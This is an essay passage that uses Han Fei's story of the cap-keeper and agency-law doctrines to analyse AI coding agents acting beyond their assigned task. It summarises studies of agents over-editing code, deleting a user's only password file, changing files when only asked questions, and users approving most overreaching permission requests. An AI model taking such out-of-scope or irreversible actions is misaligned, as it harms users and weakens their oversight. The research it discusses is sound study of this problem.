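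Ratification may still protect an agent who lacked authority. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the restatement's definition of ratification as affirming an earlier act so that it counts "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". Courts mostly use the doctrine to decide whether a principal is bound to outsiders, for example by a contract, and covering the marquis with a robe involved no outsider. But the marquis had essentially the same choice, and he declined to adopt the act as his own.

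The marquis's pleasure on waking does not count as ratification. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction from an American federal appeals court, requires a conscious decision to approve with full knowledge of the relevant events, and the marquis was pleased before he knew who had covered him. Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *Ratification* article, a person can also ratify tacitly by knowingly accepting the benefit of an obligation that someone took on for him. But the marquis learned the facts only after his warm sleep, when he could not give the benefit back. According to Harris in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, a principal may also be bound if he waits too long to object, but the marquis objected at once.

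Ratification, or approving an unauthorized act afterwards, lets a principal accept the helpful acts and reject the harmful ones. It works well when he can judge the act after the event, but badly when the harm is hidden or comes later, as with a servant who does small favours for years before asking for something improper. Han Fei would also say that a ruler who ratifies every success encourages his servants to gamble on acting without authority.

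Civil-law countries, whose legal systems descend largely from Roman law, go further. Under a doctrine called *negotiorum gestio*, someone who usefully manages another person's affairs unasked can often recover his costs. The usual example is a neighbour who repairs a burst pipe while the owner is away. In the *German Civil Code* (2002), the rules are in sections 677 to 687, under the title *Agency without specific authorisation*. The main conditions are these:

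- The helper acts for someone else, without instructions or any other entitlement to do so.
- Stepping in serves that person's interest and matches his actual or presumed wishes.
- The helper tells him as soon as he can, and waits for his decision unless delay would be dangerous.

A helper who meets the condition about interest and wishes can claim his expenses, unless he never meant to ask for them. A helper who does not meet it can still claim them if the other person ratifies what he did. If he should have realised that he was acting against the other person's wishes, he is liable for any resulting damage. A helper who fails to give notice does not lose his claim to expenses for that reason alone, but he may have to pay for any harm the failure causes.

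The robe clearly served the marquis's interest, but whether he would have wanted it is harder to judge. Most people who fall asleep in the cold would want a cover, though a ruler known to insist on separate offices might not want it from his cap-keeper. Whether the cap-keeper should have waited depends on how cold it was, because a drunk man can come to real harm on a freezing night. The marquis had to ask his attendants who had covered him, so the cap-keeper apparently had not reported it, though he may not have had time.

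A German court might never apply this rule to the cap-keeper, because he was an employee and the terms of his job would come first. An employer may discipline a worker who ignores a clear division of duties, even if the result is useful. But the rule suggests another way the marquis could have treated him. Under it, a helper recovers his expenses but usually gets no reward. This would have given a servant no reason to fetch the robe just to win favor, and it would have left an honest servant no worse off for helping. It would not have stopped a servant who wanted to get close to the marquis to harm him.

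## Should an AI agent help outside the task it was given?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by editing files, running commands or sending emails, often without anyone approving each step. Like the cap-keeper, it may notice something useful it could do that nobody asked for.

No major published work seems to apply the cap-keeper's story to AI. The closest thing is a blog post, *Cyber Confucianism*, which recommends governing large numbers of agents with Confucian ideas, including precisely defined roles. It dismisses Legalism as order maintained by violence, although precise roles were also central to Han Fei's method.

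### A bug fix and a rewritten module

In this comparison, the sleeping ruler is a user who is away while the agent works, and the robe is an action the user didn't request but turns out to like. The cap-keeper's office is the agent's scope, the actions the user has authorised explicitly or by reasonable implication. The robe-keeper is whoever is responsible for the work outside that scope, who may be a colleague, a second agent or the user.

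Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix one bug in the module that prints invoices, then goes to lunch. The agent fixes it by changing three lines. It also finds that the neighbouring module, which calculates tax, is slow and repetitive, so it rewrites all 300 lines. The tests pass, the new module is faster, and the developer is pleased when she gets back.

Han Fei would tell her to reject the rewrite because she asked for a bug fix and got something else. Some of his reasons apply well here. If she accepts the rewrite because it turned out well, she will have to judge the next unrequested change on its merits too. Passing tests are also weak evidence that the new module is right, since they cover only the cases somebody thought of and could easily miss a tax rule that applies once a year. She now has 300 lines to review, and a colleague may be halfway through changing the old module.

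But her position is easier than the marquis's, because slow code can usually wait, while he was getting colder. The agent can also prepare the rewrite as a separate proposal that takes effect only if she accepts it, an option the keeper of the cap didn't have with the robe. It could fix the bug, tell her about the tax module, and ask whether she wants it rewritten.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

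The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. It should take extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It should also stay within bounds and give users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI admits its released models do not yet fully live up to the document.

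These rules are close to Han Fei's view in chapter 43 that officials should report what they know but keep to their posts. But OpenAI is more permissive about unstated wishes. Its assistant has to respect the intent behind an instruction as well as the wording, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while keeping side effects under control. An agent could reasonably decide that fixing a bug includes adding a test for it. It would be harder to call a new tax module a missing detail, because the request was complete without one.

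### Agency law without a legal agent

Lawyers deal with unstated wishes through the idea of implied authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) connects this idea with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want even when they describe it imperfectly. The paper also finds that computer scientists, in their thinking about agents, have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with.

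An agent's loyalty matters here because an unrequested favour may not be meant for the user. If a shopping agent adds a warranty to the user's basket, it may be serving the seller or the company that runs the agent. The marquis's servants officially had only one master, but *AI Agents are not ready* points out that several parties steer an agent at once, including the user, the company that trained it, the platform that hosts it and the tools it calls.

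In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law and principal–agent economics to identify the problems that AI agents raise, but he does not claim that the law applies directly. A footnote in the 2025 preprint notes an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents under common law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. On that view, a court would look for a person or company to hold responsible rather than ask whether the coding agent had exceeded its authority, as it might with an employee.

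The preprint mentions a possible compromise in which agency law would apply more strongly to more autonomous systems. It also quotes an objection to using agency law at all. According to this objection, agency law is unhelpful in the hardest cases, where a system acts beyond its user's control, because it presumes that the AI itself bears some responsibility.

Marquis Zhao relied on incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt also doubts that these usual remedies will work on AI agents. According to the abstract of *Governing AI Agents*, all three may fail with agents that act very fast, on a very large scale, and for reasons nobody can interpret.

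### How often do agents do more than they were asked?

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) provide the closest evidence on the coding example in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They examined 7,660 successful patches, or sets of changes to a program, from 18 models. They removed each block of changed code in turn, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

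On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as human developers did. Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%). About 11% of the code blocks in the models' patches were unneeded, slightly less than in the developers' patches, but under a stricter check the models' share was higher.

The extra tests seem useful, like the robe in Han Feizi's story. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the code, the tests that agents had added caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files. The unneeded code is more like the rewritten tax module, because about 89% of it changed what the program did, so a reviewer cannot safely skip it. It was also more common on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, where about 20% of the blocks were unneeded, though human developers did about as badly.

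Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, looked for more dangerous extras. They wrote 500 harmless tasks and marked certain actions in each as out of scope. In one, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords, in a file that looks like an old backup. Across about 7,500 runs, the share in which an agent took at least one out-of-scope action varied widely. These are the rates for the three models that they ran in all four coding products:

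| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The software around a model can therefore matter more than the model. Asking did not obviously make the agent less useful, since OpenHands completed 75% of its tasks and the other products completed 70% to 74%. But the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out, which probably makes it look better than it is. All the overstepping rates may also be somewhat high, because about a quarter of the runs that the automatic judge flagged in a sample of 50 were false alarms.

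How much it helps to spell out the scope is less clear. In a hand-picked set of 76 tasks, Qu and colleagues deleted the paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do, and GLM-4.6's rate of overstepping in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. In the full benchmark, where other features of the tasks also varied, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

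Some AI agents change files when the user has only asked a question. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had another model continue in the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the simulated user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a certain design, and the agent edited three files. Some of these edits were minor. A human checker disagreed with the automatic judge in three of ten sampled cases because the agent had changed only comments or documents.

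The largest source on ordinary use is Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They searched 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 10.2% of these episodes the agent had gone beyond the request on its own initiative, and in 38.3% it had broken an explicit instruction. Nine in ten episodes led only to extra effort for the developer and a loss of trust. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority.

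Tang and colleagues counted only complaints, so these figures can't show how often people like what an overstepping agent does. The study would not have counted the marquis if he had been pleased and gone back to sleep.

### When no agent fetches the robe

Agents also make the robe-keeper's mistake. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Each team had eight coders and a manager that split the work into eight parts.

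The teams leaned much further toward saving money. Teams using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents using the same model. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But in a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

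Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it if they noticed. Together, these behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap. This figure is a little uncertain because the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The link was weaker in the news task.

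A coder that keeps to its own part of the program is doing what Han Fei would want. Srinivasan and colleagues agree that this can be sensible, since agents that take initiative freely can also do harm. The problem was that the manager assigned eight jobs but made no one responsible for the safety of the whole program, whereas the marquis had a robe-keeper whose job was to keep him covered.

In the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not help enough, perhaps because each could leave the job to another, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager did not help enough either, since reporting is of little use if nobody has looked for the problem. This second result is more awkward for Han Fei, who asked roughly the same of officials.

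Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points over an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the gain was about 32 points. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

Han Fei would approve of giving this job to one agent, since everyone then knows which one to blame, but not of letting that agent do work that belongs to any of the others. The palace equivalent would be a servant in charge of the marquis's comfort who could fetch a robe or a cap as needed.

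### Where the story fits badly

The cap-keeper knew roughly what his job was from his title, but an agent often has to guess what a user wants. Tang and colleagues found that in 44% of the cases where an agent misread what a developer wanted, the developer had left an important gap in the request. If a developer asks for a bug fix and the same bug is in the next file, she probably wants the agent to fix both. Han Fei's method gives no clear answer when part of the task is unstated.

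Training also differs from punishment. The marquis punishes the cap-keeper partly to make other servants afraid to copy him. An AI developer does not need to frighten a model, because training directly makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well. The harshness of Han Fei's penalties therefore has no obvious counterpart in AI training.

Han Feizi's warning about rewards does have a parallel in AI training. If a developer scores a model only on whether its code passes the tests, the score does not discourage needless changes. Lim and Neo report a suggestion that Kimi K3 takes too much initiative because it was trained on long tasks. As a gentle remedy, Goel and colleagues recommend cutting unneeded blocks out of the examples before training a model on them.

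A strict rule can also allow harm that the agent could easily prevent. Suppose that while fixing the invoice bug, the agent sees that a mistyped date will make another program delete all the customer records at noon. The developer is at lunch until one and isn't answering messages. An agent that never acts outside its task would fix the invoices and let the records be deleted. Few users would accept this, though Han Fei might, since he admired a king who kept his parks closed during a famine.

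### Stakes, reversibility and the chance to ask

A more useful rule would depend on whether the action can be undone, how much harm it would do if the agent were wrong, and whether there is time to ask. In the noon example, the agent should pause the deletion and tell the developer at once. The agent may have misunderstood, since companies sometimes delete records on purpose, but then she can restart the program at one o'clock and lose only an hour. The agent should not rewrite the deletion program, because pausing it is enough.

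The same rule leads to different answers in the other cases. An extra test takes little work and is easy to remove, so the agent can add it and mention it afterwards. The tax module can wait for the developer's decision. The agent should not delete an old-looking password file without asking, even if it has to wait all night, because the loss could be permanent and an untidy folder does little harm. This also follows from the earlier calculation, in which a ruler should allow less uninvited help when a mistake would harm him more.

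The rule relies on the agent to recognise what it cannot undo, which it can fail to do. In the tidy-up task, three of the four products that Qu and colleagues tried deleted the password file. It is therefore sensible to add backups and permissions that the agent cannot change, at least for anything the user could not bear to lose.

Asking the user is not a complete safeguard either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting things.

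The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the group that judged every action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then often said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Yan counted anything outside the original request as overreach, so some users may have liked the extra help, as the marquis liked the robe. But Yan cites research suggesting that people pay less attention to permission requests as they see more of them. If an agent asks about every extra test, its user may have stopped reading the requests by the time it asks about the password file.
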